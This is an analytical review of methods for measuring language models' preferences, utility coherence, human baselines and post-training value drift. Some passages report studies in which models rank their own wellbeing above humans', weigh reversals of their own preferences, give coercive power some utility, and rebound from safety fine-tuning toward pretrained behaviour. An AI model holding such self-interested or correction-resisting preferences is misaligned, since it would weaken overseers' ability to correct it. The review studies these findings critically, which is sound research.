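| 1, 0, −1 | 12, 10, 8 | 0.16 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11, 10, 9 | 9, 10, 11 | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The functions in the first row represent the same preferences, and those in the second row represent opposite ones. Cosine similarity suggests the reverse.

EPIC and STARC come from reinforcement learning, where researchers compare reward functions. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced EPIC in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). Their problem was harder than comparing two lists, because two rewards can look very different and still lead to the same behaviour over a sequence of steps. For example, a designer can pay a robot for approaching its goal and charge it the same amount for moving away again, without changing which route is best. In general, adding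 γ·F(s′) − F(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ never changes the best policy, where F is any function of the state and γ is the discount on future rewards. This is called potential shaping. EPIC first converts each reward R into a standard form that removes it:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

The average E is over states S and S′ and actions A drawn independently of the current step. EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standard forms and turns it into a distance:

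EPIC distance = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. A list of outcomes with no sequence of steps has no shaping to remove, so the formula applies directly to the correlation between the utilities.

Skalse, Farnik and colleagues proposed STARC (2023), a family of distances with a stronger guarantee than EPIC's. They showed that a small EPIC distance doesn't generally limit how badly an agent can do on one reward when it optimises the other. Unlike EPIC, STARC takes account of which transitions can actually happen in the environment when it standardises a reward. It then divides each standardised reward by its size and measures how far apart the results are. A small STARC distance limits the worst possible loss as a share of the range between the best and worst policies, and a large one guarantees that a substantial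 loss is possible. For a plain list of outcomes, the version of STARC that uses straight-line distance equals √(2(1 − ρ)), which is twice EPIC, so the choice between them matters for agents that act over many steps but not for Mazeika and colleagues' 500 outcomes.

Whatever formula is used, the measured distance between two models depends on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose two models agree on eight easy outcomes, four with a utility of 3 and four with −3, but disagree on two contested ones. The first model gives these 0.5 and −0.5, and the second gives them −0.5 and 0.5. Across all ten outcomes, the correlation is 0.986 and the EPIC distance is only 0.08. For the two contested outcomes alone, the EPIC distance is 1. If those outcomes are about whose life to save, this is the disagreement a researcher would most want to find. A list with asteroid strikes, nuclear wars and free kayaks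 has many easy outcomes, so papers should report distances by subject as well as overall.

Correlation-based distances also don't measure how decisive a model is. A model that chooses x over y 60% of the time can have the same standardised utilities as one that chooses x 99% of the time. Post-training could turn a weak preference into a nearly certain choice, and EPIC would show no drift. Comparing the choice probabilities directly would detect the change.

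The order of the options can strongly affect a base model's answers, and averaging over both orders then pulls the measured preferences toward indifference. In the earlier hypothetical item with the options "for" and "against", cancelling the position effect revealed a 60% preference, but averaging over the two orders would give only 55%. A trained model with the same preferences but no position effect would therefore look more opinionated than its base.

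Mazeika and colleagues used simulated people to measure the distance to humans. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer in the role of American politicians, and the resulting utilities correlated at 0.98 for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez but at only 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump. They also simulated a citizens' assembly, with six citizens per question whose profiles came from census data, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match the assembly's votes. On held-out questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This shows that supervised fine-tuning can move a fitted utility function toward a chosen target. But the target votes came from a language model simulating Americans, so the result doesn't show that the fine-tuned model moved closer to real Americans.

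### What a neutral option changes

A forced choice makes a model pick an option even when it has no preference. Khan and colleagues tested whether this format produced GPT-4o's ranking of lives by having the model compare every pair of the 11 countries from the exchange-rate analysis on two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair, and every country scored 0.50.

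Khan and colleagues conclude that the ranking is largely a product of the question format. They averaged ratings instead of fitting utility curves, so they reproduced the general finding of unequal values but not the exchange rates. Their result undermines the claim that the choices reveal how much the model values different lives. It does not challenge the finding that forced choices are coherent, since a model can choose consistently whenever it has to choose.

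Defenders of the method can reply that the forced choices still contain information. Averaging over both orders turns a habit of always choosing the same letter into a 50–50 result, so a country that wins in both orders has some advantage. Developers may also have trained the model to answer "no preference" about human lives, just as a person might give the polite answer in an interview and still act on a bias. Flat utility curves could also reconcile the results. With flat curves, a model that favours one country 59% of the time could reasonably say that it has no preference and still have an exchange rate of 10 to 1, which would exaggerate a real leaning.

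Other models also choose neutrality, as GPT-4o did. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed the answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends". The models gave one of these two neutral answers in 48.2% to 100% of the comparisons. The choices were between 16 values rather than lives, so the results don't directly test the exchange rates, but they show how often a forced choice may hide a neutral answer that a model would otherwise give.

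Mahajan and colleagues then compared each model's ranking of the values with the ranking implied by its forced choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B also had to choose a side in the questions about abstract values, its two rankings correlated at about 0.2. When it could answer those questions neutrally and the researchers dropped the neutral answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7. Forced answers to close comparisons had apparently added noise, while the preferences the model expressed voluntarily carried over to the dilemmas. This is good evidence that some of the preferences are not just products of the question format. When models could also answer neutrally in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to near or below zero for many of them, because too few decisive choices remained for a reliable ranking.

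The two neutral answers also mean different things. A utility function can represent "Equal Preference" by giving two outcomes the same number, but it can't represent "Depends", which implies that the ranking depends on details missing from the description. Frequent "Depends" answers would count against coherence, because a utility function requires a ranking of every pair. To tell indifference from a missing preference, a researcher could improve one option slightly, for example by adding one life. An indifferent model should then choose the improved option, while a model without a settled preference may stay neutral.

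### One function for every kind of question

The tests of coherence so far each use one question format, so a function that predicts new forced choices from old ones may still fail when the researcher asks about the same preferences in another way. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested this by using money to put the answers to different questions on one scale. They gave six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, a description of a person's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Some questions asked for the most the person would pay for an item. Others asked how much one offer's price would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another offer.

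The model's answers should be consistent with each other. For example, a model might estimate that the person would pay up to $400 for flight X, which costs $300, and up to $500 for flight Y, which costs $350. Then X is worth $100 more than its price and Y $150 more, so the price of Y could rise by $50 before the person stopped preferring it. If the model answers $20 when asked directly how much the price could rise, the two estimates differ by $30, or about 9% of the flights' average price.

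Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, and looked for the set of item values that best fitted all the average answers. In five of the models, no single set of values could explain the answers in any of the nine groups of questions, and in Qwen 3.6 27B the same was true of four groups. The error left after fitting was 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. Models favoured opposite offers under the two types of question in 2.1% to 12.5% of the comparisons, depending on the model, by margins too large to be chance.

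This is an objection to the coherence of magnitudes. Mazeika and colleagues' low rate of cycles is compatible with it, because preferences can be ordered without cycles even if the distances between outcomes don't add up. Their lottery tests partly answer the objection because they check magnitudes, but those tests also rely on forced choices. Ford and colleagues asked for judgments on behalf of a described person, and a model may estimate someone else's budget inconsistently and still have consistent preferences of its own. People also give inconsistent answers about what they would pay, and the study had no human respondents, so it can't show whether models are less consistent than people. Exchange rates depend entirely on magnitudes, so they are the results that most need to be checked with a second kind of question.

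### The same choice inside a different task

In use, a model usually makes choices while writing something for someone, rather than picking between a bare A and B. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models compare 50 outcomes in a neutral setting and while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models could reason in up to 768 tokens before choosing. The researchers fitted a separate Thurstonian model to each setting, with 122,500 choices per model in total.

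The overall order hardly changed between settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, because averting a death ranked above receiving money, and receiving money above owing it, almost everywhere. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. As in the constructed example with ten outcomes, the easy outcomes kept the correlation high despite disagreement about the contested ones. For Qwen3 30B, the correlation across outcomes about human life fell to 0.42 between the two most different settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above averting one death for six of seven world regions when it was writing a school essay, but for none of them in the neutral, news and Reddit settings.

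Exchange rates also varied across the five settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate was 2.47 times the smallest. Trhlik and colleagues calculated these rates by setting the utility of "no change" to zero and dividing one outcome's utility by another's, whereas Mazeika and colleagues derived theirs from logarithmic curves. Division gives unstable results when the second utility is small. If it falls from 0.2 to 0.1, a rate of 10 becomes 20. Comparing the largest and smallest of five estimates also picks up some sampling noise. In the more cautious comparison, with a fixed, large sum of money, the rate between money and human life still varied by a factor of 1.89 at the median.

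Mazeika and colleagues tested whether their utilities were stable and found high correlations across seven languages, different phrasings and option labels, and long software logs placed before the question. None of these changes made the choice part of a new task. In a related experiment on country rankings, Trhlik and colleagues found that changing the task significantly altered Llama 3.3 70B's rankings in 22 of 60 comparisons, compared with 3 of 30 for paraphrasing and 8 of 150 for changes in temperature.

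The choices can be coherent within each setting, so this objection mainly challenges the idea that a model has one utility function across settings. The neutral prompt's rankings have no special status either, because they differed from the others more than those of any setting except Reddit. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that the models may only be adapting to each user's apparent expectations, as a person writing for a teacher and for Reddit would. Which explanation is right matters little for measuring drift. If a trained model's utilities differ from its base model's by less than they differ between a news article and a school essay, there is little evidence of a change in values.

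### Preferences without incentives

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, work harder to bring about outcomes they value. They first fitted utility functions for outcomes in four areas, such as saving people of various nationalities and adopting different policies. The functions predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 0.944, so the preferences were coherent by the usual standard.

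The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translated Chinese texts. The prompt described each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. One version of the prompt named an outcome that the model ranked high, and the other named one that it ranked low. Three judge models compared the two entries without being told which version had produced each.

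| What the prompts varied | Share of wins for the first version | Combinations of model and task with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred or less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Instruction to make a strong effort, or none | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The models did better work when a prompt asked for it, so they had room to improve, and the judges could recognise the improvement. The prospect of a preferred outcome made no detectable difference, even when the gap in utility was larger. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated outcome. On the essay task, there was still no detectable difference when the models could reason first.

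This is the strongest evidence against reading a fitted utility function as a set of motives, though it doesn't bear on whether the model's choices are coherent. Zhou and Ackerman partly acknowledge its limits. The 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so a small effect remains possible, and they did not test the most capable models because of the cost. A model may also ignore a fictional sponsor because it doesn't believe the money exists. That explanation is weakened by the effect of harmful outcomes, since entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written for no cause. The researchers had picked causes that developers probably train models to avoid, which suggests that post-training can make an outcome affect behaviour in a way that a fitted preference alone does not.

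Fitted preferences can still predict what a model chooses or recommends. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns but had mixed or no effects on task performance. If training changes a model's fitted utilities, its advice and refusals are therefore the first places to look for consequences.

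## When a preference counts as non-human

A preference is non-human if people who answer the same questions in the same format never, or almost never, show the same pattern of choices. Establishing this requires evidence from both people and the model. For example, GPT-4o's fitted utility is higher for its own wellbeing than for that of a middle-class American, which Mazeika and colleagues describe as selfish. But most people would probably rank their own wellbeing above a stranger's too, so selfishness alone doesn't distinguish the model from people.

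### Condemned, rare and uniform preferences

Many preferences that most people would condemn are still human. In the Moral Machine experiment, people from 233 countries made 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should save when it can't avoid a crash. Researchers summarise the answers with the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the change in how often people save a group when one of its attributes changes. If people save a group 80% of the time when it consists of humans and 20% of the time when it consists of pets, the AMCE for species is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) reports an actual human figure of about 0.6. People also favour characters of high social status over those of low status, with an AMCE of 0.3, even though saving an executive over a homeless man because of rank is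 hard to defend.

Rare preferences still count as human. Always saving the dog is an unusual view, but a survey of this size would probably include several people who hold it.

A preference is harder to classify when many people hold it but no population holds it as uniformly as the model does. GPT-4's average marginal component effect (AMCE) for saving humans over pets was above 0.9, while the human average was 0.6. That average could come from a public in which 60% always save the humans and 40% choose at random. GPT-4 would then answer much like the 60%, although no random sample of people would agree so strongly. Whether this counts as a difference from humans depends on whether the model stands for one person or for a population. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) discusses both readings.

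Some measures of human-likeness give higher scores to more uniform responses. The same work describes a comparison in economic games in which a random response from a language model was more probable under the human distribution than a random person's response. Suppose 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B. A random person's choice has an average probability of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while a model that always chooses A scores 0.60 and so counts as more human-like than a random person.

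### Three candidate tests

A researcher could call a preference non-human if it falls outside the range of averages for human groups. GPT-4's preference for humans over pets might count as non-human by this test, but so would the preferences of anyone with firm views, because a group's average is less extreme than many of its members. The result also depends on how many groups the survey covers, since adding a group can widen the range but never narrow it. Comparing the model with individual people avoids misclassifying everyone with firm views, and setting the cutoff at, say, the most extreme 1% of people makes the result depend less on how many groups are covered.

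A model could also stay within the human range on each question and still give a combination of answers that no person gives. The table compares the human averages with two results from bin Ahmad and Takemoto. The last column gives approximate values for a group of models that includes Claude 3 Opus.

| AMCE | People | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | above 0.9 | 0.9 |
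| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Fit over unfit characters | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

The Claude models also favoured low status over high status, at −0.3. Many people might save the passengers, the unfit or the poor. The comparison uses only the human average, so we can't tell whether anyone has all of these preferences at once.

With enough questions, however, nearly everyone gives a unique combination of answers. Thirty yes/no questions allow over a billion combinations. The test therefore has to account for how unusual individual people are, which the nearest-neighbour comparison suggested earlier for value profiles would do. If only 1% of people are more than 0.4 from their nearest neighbour, a model at 0.6 from its nearest person is more isolated than 99% of people.

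Another test would classify preferences by their object. It would count any preference about copies of oneself or retraining by gradient descent as non-human, because people experience neither. This test ignores what the model prefers, so it would give the same result for a model that was indifferent to its copies as for one that wanted a million of them.

Some of these questions have a close human counterpart. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) describes a game by Keeling and colleagues in which a model chooses 1, 2 or 3 and is told that 3 gives the best score but also causes brief pain of a stated intensity. Claude 3.5 gave up points to avoid pain but not to gain pleasure. People could play the same game, but they know they can feel the pain they are warned about, which may not be true of a model. Comparing their answers with the model's would show whether the trade-off follows a human pattern, but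 not whether people and the model are trading off the same thing.

### Four hard cases

GPT-4o's preference for itself resembles human self-interest, except that the self is an AI. To compare the two, a researcher could ask people to choose between a year of healthy life for themselves and one for a middle-class American. People would favour themselves, so GPT-4o's preference would count as human by this test. GPT-4o also ranked the activist Malala Yousafzai above itself, which many people might not do.

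The ranking placed another AI agent above three of the ten named public figures. Researchers can test this preference on people without any substitution by asking whether they would rather help an AI agent or a politician they dislike. If hardly anyone chose the AI agent, the model's preference would be a good candidate for a non-human preference.

GPT-4o values lives differently by country, ranking them from most to least valued as Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, a cross-post of Arctotherium's analysis of newer models, puts GPT-4o's exchange rate at roughly 20 American lives to one Nigerian life. Ordinary national bias would not produce this ranking. If people in each country favoured their own and treated the others equally, averaging equal samples from all eleven would give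 every country the same value. But the order runs roughly from poorer countries to richer ones, so a human donor who gave priority to poorer countries might rank lives in a similar order, even if the size of GPT-4o's gap is not human.

To measure how models discount future money, Mazeika and colleagues offered them $1,000 now or another sum in 1 to 60 months, and found the delayed sum that each model valued as much as the immediate one. GPT-4o's valuations followed a hyperbolic curve, 1/(1 + kt), where t is the delay and k is the discount rate. People also tend to discount hyperbolically. If k is 0.1 per month, $1,000 is worth $455 at a delay of one year and $143 at five years. An exponential curve with the same drop in the first month would give $319 and $3.

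Discount curves with the same shape can have very different rates. With k = 0.001, $1,000 in five years is worth $943 today. Mazeika and colleagues compared the shape with earlier research on people but didn't ask people the same questions. The claim that a preference is human-like therefore lacks a direct human comparison, as does the claim that it isn't.

Mazeika and colleagues measured how models value changes to their own preferences. They took pairs of outcomes and, for each pair, described a future in which the model's preference had flipped. The severity of a reversal is the difference between the two outcomes' utilities, so if a model gives a utility of 2.0 to curing a disease and 0.5 to receiving a kayak, the severity is 1.5. They calculated the correlation between severity and the utility of the reversed future. A negative correlation means that the model assigns lower utility to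 more severe reversals, and larger models tended to have lower correlations.

A person would probably also dislike the thought of becoming someone who would take the kayak over the cure, since anyone who judges a future self by present values has a reason to object. The non-human result might be a model that didn't mind at all. Many developers would prefer such a model because they want to be able to correct its values, so a model whose values are further from people's can be safer.

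### The missing human baseline

The argument against calling the best-known exchange rates non-human has five steps:

1. To call a preference non-human is to say that people don't have it.
2. Evidence for this has to include what people prefer.
3. Answers depend on the wording and format of a question, so the human answers should come from the same items in the same format.
4. Mazeika and colleagues published their exchange rates without such answers.
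5. The rates therefore don't show that the preferences behind them are non-human.

The third step holds for an exchange rate of 10 to 1, because flat utility curves can turn a slight preference into a rate of that size. If people's answers to the same forced choices also gave flat curves, people might have high exchange rates too. Human answers would then be a check on the method as well as a baseline for the model. A defender could still question the step for extreme preferences, since nobody would need a matching survey to call a model's willingness to sacrifice a million people for a kayak non-human.

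In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that the outcomes have no common baseline state. A model that believes cancer has already been cured may assign little utility to the news that it has been. Such assumptions could also affect how respondents value lives. A respondent who assumes that rich countries already treat most illnesses may find news of a rescue in Nigeria more significant than news of one in the United States. A human replication would have to tell both people and models the starting situation.

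There seems to be no published human replication of the exchange-rate questions. One obstacle is the number of answers required. For 500 outcomes, the method asks about 8,965 pairs 20 times each, for a total of 179,300 answers. At ten seconds per answer, one person would need about 500 hours. Researchers would have to divide the work among many people, which changes what the probabilities mean. The fitted utilities would look the same whether 60% of people always chose X and 40% always chose Y, or each person chose X 60% of the time.

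Newer studies also lack human answers to compare with the models'. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked models what is right, what people would do and what the model itself would do about a wrongdoer, and varied how close the relationship was. It had no human answers to its scenarios, so it could not test how accurately the models predicted human behaviour. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised the models' salary estimates by about 10%. Comparing these estimates with real salaries can show that the models overestimate, but not whether people would overestimate less.

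### The same dilemmas for people and models

Moral Machine dilemmas offer the largest human baseline. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) tested four models, and bin Ahmad and Takemoto extended the test to 52, most of which answered between 10,000 and 50,000 dilemmas. In each dilemma, the model had to choose one of two cases. The researchers calculated average marginal component effects (AMCEs) for nine attributes and measured the straight-line distance between these values and the human averages.

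This distance can be the same whether a model exaggerates a human preference or reverses it. People average +0.1 on preferring pedestrians over passengers, so models at +0.6 and −0.4 are equally far from them. Updates sometimes switched a model from one to the other. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers (−0.7), and a later one strongly favoured pedestrians (+0.7). The preference reversed, but its distance from the human average fell only from 0.8 to 0.6.

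The clearest reversals of human preferences concern the number of lives saved. PaLM 2 and Llama 3.1 8B both had an AMCE of about −0.3 for saving the larger group, compared with a human average of 0.6 to 0.7. Consistently saving fewer people would be a strong candidate for a non-human preference. In a small model, though, it could also result from misreading the dilemma, so a researcher should first check that the model can identify which case saves more people.

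Larger models come closer to the human averages, but slowly. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations and found that the distance D falls with the number of parameters S as

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

A model ten times as large is about 21% closer to people, so halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times as large. Size accounted for half of the variation in distance on a logarithmic scale. Takemoto mostly left out base models because their answers were unreliable, so the trend does not show what post-training contributed. He also used a single global average to represent people. Without the distances between countries or individuals, the results can show which of two models is closer to that average, but not whether either is within the human range.

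The format also differed slightly between people and models. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, turned the dilemmas into text in 107 languages and gave them to 19 models. They removed the choice between swerving and driving on because the word "swerving" biased the answers. They also wrote the start of each answer so that the model had to choose. Very few models matched people's preferences overall, although the match was about as good in minor languages as in major ones. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) also found deviations from human preferences, some very strong, that varied with the prompt language.

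Jin and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so a model that gives a 60% probability to saving the younger group in every dilemma would save it every time. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts models' "almost deterministic" preferences with graded human answers, but some of those preferences may come from the temperature setting. This setting can't explain all of them, because bin Ahmad and Takemoto used each model's default settings and still found near-deterministic answers.

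### Choosing between life stories

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a matched format. The researchers showed people pairs of completed life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories varied in income, age at death, hardship at work and other details. The sample, weighted to match the American population, had 2,907 people and 29,748 choices. GPT-5.4 then chose between the lives in the same pairs, either immediately or after reasoning.

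| | People | GPT-5.4, direct | GPT-5.4, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with another person's choice | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Correlation with own repeated choice | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Estimated share of random answers | 30% | 9% | 6% |
| Estimated agreement with the majority's true preference | 80% | 86% | 92% |

The model predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, in large part because the model was more consistent. When people saw the same pair of stories again four weeks later, they changed their answer about a quarter of the time. To separate this noise from real disagreement, the researchers assumed that people sometimes answer at random and otherwise follow their true preference. With the noise removed, an average of 80% of people preferred the same story in each pair.

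This is useful for examining a preference that looks too uniform. GPT-5.4 was much less noisy than people, but there is only weak evidence that it sided with the majority more often than a typical person does. Its two estimates have standard errors of about 12 percentage points, so they are compatible with both 80% and 100%.

The model's trade-offs were close to people's in some respects. Relative to income, it valued a longer life about 45% more than people did when it answered directly and about 127% more after reasoning, though only the second difference was statistically clear. The order of the two stories also affected the choices, and it pushed GPT-5.4's direct answers in the opposite direction from people's, about five times as strongly. This order effect is well outside the human average, but it would not count as a value.

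The study prompted GPT-5.4 to answer as a human would, so it measures how well the model can reproduce human preferences. It doesn't show which preferences the model expresses when it answers as itself. A model could do well on this test and still rank its own wellbeing above that of humans.

### Preferring machine-written text

*AI-AI Bias* (2024), the preprint of a 2025 PNAS paper by Laurito and colleagues, reports that language models favour text written by language models. This looks like a good candidate for a non-human preference, because the models seem to favour their own kind. The baseline is an initial experiment with people who didn't know who had written each text. The table gives the share of human choices that went to the machine-written text, calculated from the published counts, beside the ratio given in the paper's text.

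| Texts | From the counts | In the text |
|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions, GPT-3.5 | 34% | 0.29 |
| Product descriptions, GPT-4 | 30% | 0.28 |
| Paper abstracts, GPT-3.5 | 53% | 0.46 |
| Paper abstracts, GPT-4 | 65% | 0.60 |

The two sets of figures differ, and for GPT-3.5's abstracts one is above 50% and the other below. In both sets, people preferred human-written product descriptions and GPT-4's abstracts. A model that favours machine-written product descriptions therefore has the opposite preference to these readers. If it favours GPT-4's abstracts, it shares their preference, and the abstracts may simply be better written.

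People also favour text they believe a human wrote. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), readers had little preference between unlabelled human and AI text, but they preferred text labelled "Human Generated", even when the researchers had swapped the labels. Giving models the same swapped labels would show whether they favour the supposed author or the style of the text.

### Preferences that are dangerous whoever holds them

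For safety, it may not matter whether a dangerous preference is also a human one. People have often wanted to gain power over others by force, and a capable model that wanted the same would be dangerous. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models generally gave coercive power lower utility, but some capable models did not. It would be a mistake to wait for a human survey before worrying about those models.

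The reply is right about danger, but it also means that danger and distance from people are different measurements. A model could match the human distribution exactly and still be dangerous, or it could be far from that distribution because it shows no favouritism. The reply therefore supports calling the preference dangerous, but not any claim about how far it is from human values.

Uniformity can make even an ordinary preference dangerous. If 60% of loan officers favour one kind of applicant and 40% favour another, both kinds can find a willing lender. If every bank uses the same model and it always favours the applicants preferred by the 60%, the others can't find one. Each decision would look human, but the overall pattern would be unlike what a population of people produces.

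## Telling drift from a return to the human-like prior

Further training may move an assistant's values back toward those of its base model or toward values it never had before. Both changes increase its distance from the original assistant, so a researcher also needs to compare it with the base model to detect a return. The researcher needs human answers as well to find out whether that return brings the model closer to living people.

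### Two references and a third

Suppose 70% of people answer yes to a moral question, as in the earlier hypothetical survey. A base model answers yes 50% of the time, and post-training raises this to 90%. Further training then produces either checkpoint C3, which says yes 70% of the time, or C4, which says yes 99% of the time.

| | Says yes | KL from the assistant (nats) | KL from the base model (nats) | Distance from people (points) |
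|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 0.511 | 0 | 20 |
| Assistant | 90% | 0 | 0.368 | 20 |
| C3 | 70% | 0.154 | 0.082 | 0 |
| C4 | 99% | 0.071 | 0.637 | 29 |

The KL from the assistant rises for both C3 and C4, and it rises more for C3, so a developer who tracks only this measure can't tell that C3 has moved back toward the base model. The KL from the base model distinguishes the two, because it falls from 0.368 to 0.082 for C3 and rises to 0.637 for C4.

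The size of the fall in KL can be misleading. C3 is halfway back to the base model in percentage points, but its KL from the base has dropped by 78%, because KL grows roughly with the square of the gap when the gap is small. If C3 kept moving until it answered yes 50% of the time, its KL from the base would be zero and it would again be 20 points away from people.

When a question has more than two possible answers, a falling KL from the base model doesn't guarantee a return to it. Suppose the base model supports a policy 40% of the time, opposes it 40% and is neutral the other 20%. Post-training leaves 5% support, 5% opposition and 90% neutrality, and later training produces 65%, 5% and 30%. The KL from the base falls from 1.15 to 0.33 nats, but opposition is still at 5% and support is well above the base model's 40%. Researchers should therefore check the share of each answer as well as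 the KL.

### Evidence for resistance and rebound

The main evidence that models return toward their pretrained state comes from *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024). They call a model elastic if a simple procedure can bring it close to its original state with far less data than post-training used. Elasticity has two parts. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution. Rebound is a post-trained model's tendency to return to that distribution, and to return faster the more post-training it has had.

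Their theoretical argument treats a language model as a compression program. A text to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so learning to predict a dataset amounts to learning to compress it. Ji and colleagues consider a model fitted to a large pretraining dataset D₁, a smaller post-training dataset D₂ and a very small new dataset D₃. They derive that, as D₃ grows, the compression of D₂ changes about k times as fast as that of D₁, where

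k = |D₁| / |D₂|

and a constant factor is left out. If k is 10,000 and the new data cost the post-training set 0.1 bits per token, they cost the pretraining set only about 0.00001. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. The derivation assumes that the datasets are unrelated and that their probabilities follow the same heavy-tailed distribution. It also assumes that the model fits all three datasets at once, which is harder to accept because developers train on them one after another, and the pretraining text is absent from the last stage. With enough training on D₃ alone, a model would fit D₃ whatever the size of the other two. The published signs are also a problem, because Ji and colleagues define the normalised compression rate as a constant minus the code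 length. The increase they derive would therefore mean better compression, yet they interpret it as a loss.

To test resistance, the researchers fine-tuned three Llama base models on each of three datasets, saving a checkpoint after each third of the data. They collected the checkpoints' responses to new prompts, then trained each checkpoint in a pair on the other's responses. Training the later checkpoint on the earlier one's responses gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, by 0.0002 to 0.0961, with a median of 0.016.

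The direction is consistent, but the two losses come from different target texts. If later checkpoints write more varied responses, those responses are harder to predict, so training on them gives a higher loss even when nothing pulls the model back. Subtracting the entropy of each set of responses (the lowest loss any model could reach on that set) would remove this effect. The backward runs also led to an earlier fine-tuned checkpoint rather than to the base model.

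The rebound experiments used Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B. In one, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned the models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews and then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. A classifier measured how often the models' own reviews were positive. The other used safe and then unsafe responses, and a separate model scored safety. In both, models trained on more of the first kind of data started with better scores but lost them faster and ended up lower. The decline was fast at first and then slowed. Ji and colleagues attribute the fast phase to rebound and the slow phase to resistance near the pretraining distribution.

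However, neither score measures distance from the base model. If a base model writes positive reviews 50% of the time and fine-tuning raises this to 95%, training on negative reviews will take the model down through 50% even if nothing attracts it to that level. The decline might level off near the base model's rate or near that of the negative training data. Measuring KL from the base model at every checkpoint would help distinguish these outcomes. If the KL reached a minimum and then rose while the score kept falling, the model would have gone past its base.

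Ji and colleagues also ran the review experiment in reverse, with negative reviews first, and found the same pattern. This rules out the possibility that negative reviews are just easier to learn. But a model that loses whatever it learned first could be returning to the base model or just following the newest data. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes fine-tuning in terms of a driving force and an opposing rebound force, and reports that models resist changes of state in both directions. Its theory predicts that the strength of the rebound depends on how narrow the target distribution is. Resistance in both directions fits a base model that lies between the two trained states, but it would also fit a general resistance to change that doesn't pull the model toward any particular state.

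### From small experiments to large models and human values

Ji and colleagues found that rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. They compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and TinyLlama checkpoints saved after 0.1 to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. With more parameters or more pretraining, the initial decline was faster and the later decline was slower. The pattern also appeared in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, and when they used DPO for the reversal.

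A larger or better-trained model may also learn faster from a few examples, whichever direction they push its values. Measuring how quickly the same models learn an unrelated task would show how much of the trend comes from learning speed.

Frontier models differ from these in how much post-training they receive, and the argument depends on k. At 200 tokens per example, 10,000 examples contain 2 million tokens, so k is 1.5 million for a model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens. For a hypothetical recipe with a million examples of 500 tokens and 15 trillion tokens of pretraining, k is 30,000. The predicted imbalance is 50 times smaller but still large. The formula doesn't fit reinforcement learning well, because the model generates its training text as it goes, so D₂ has no fixed size. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that cost kept them from testing elasticity throughout pretraining and post-training.

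Further training doesn't always move an assistant back toward its base model. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, preferences acquired in one round of fine-tuning largely survived later DPO on balanced data.

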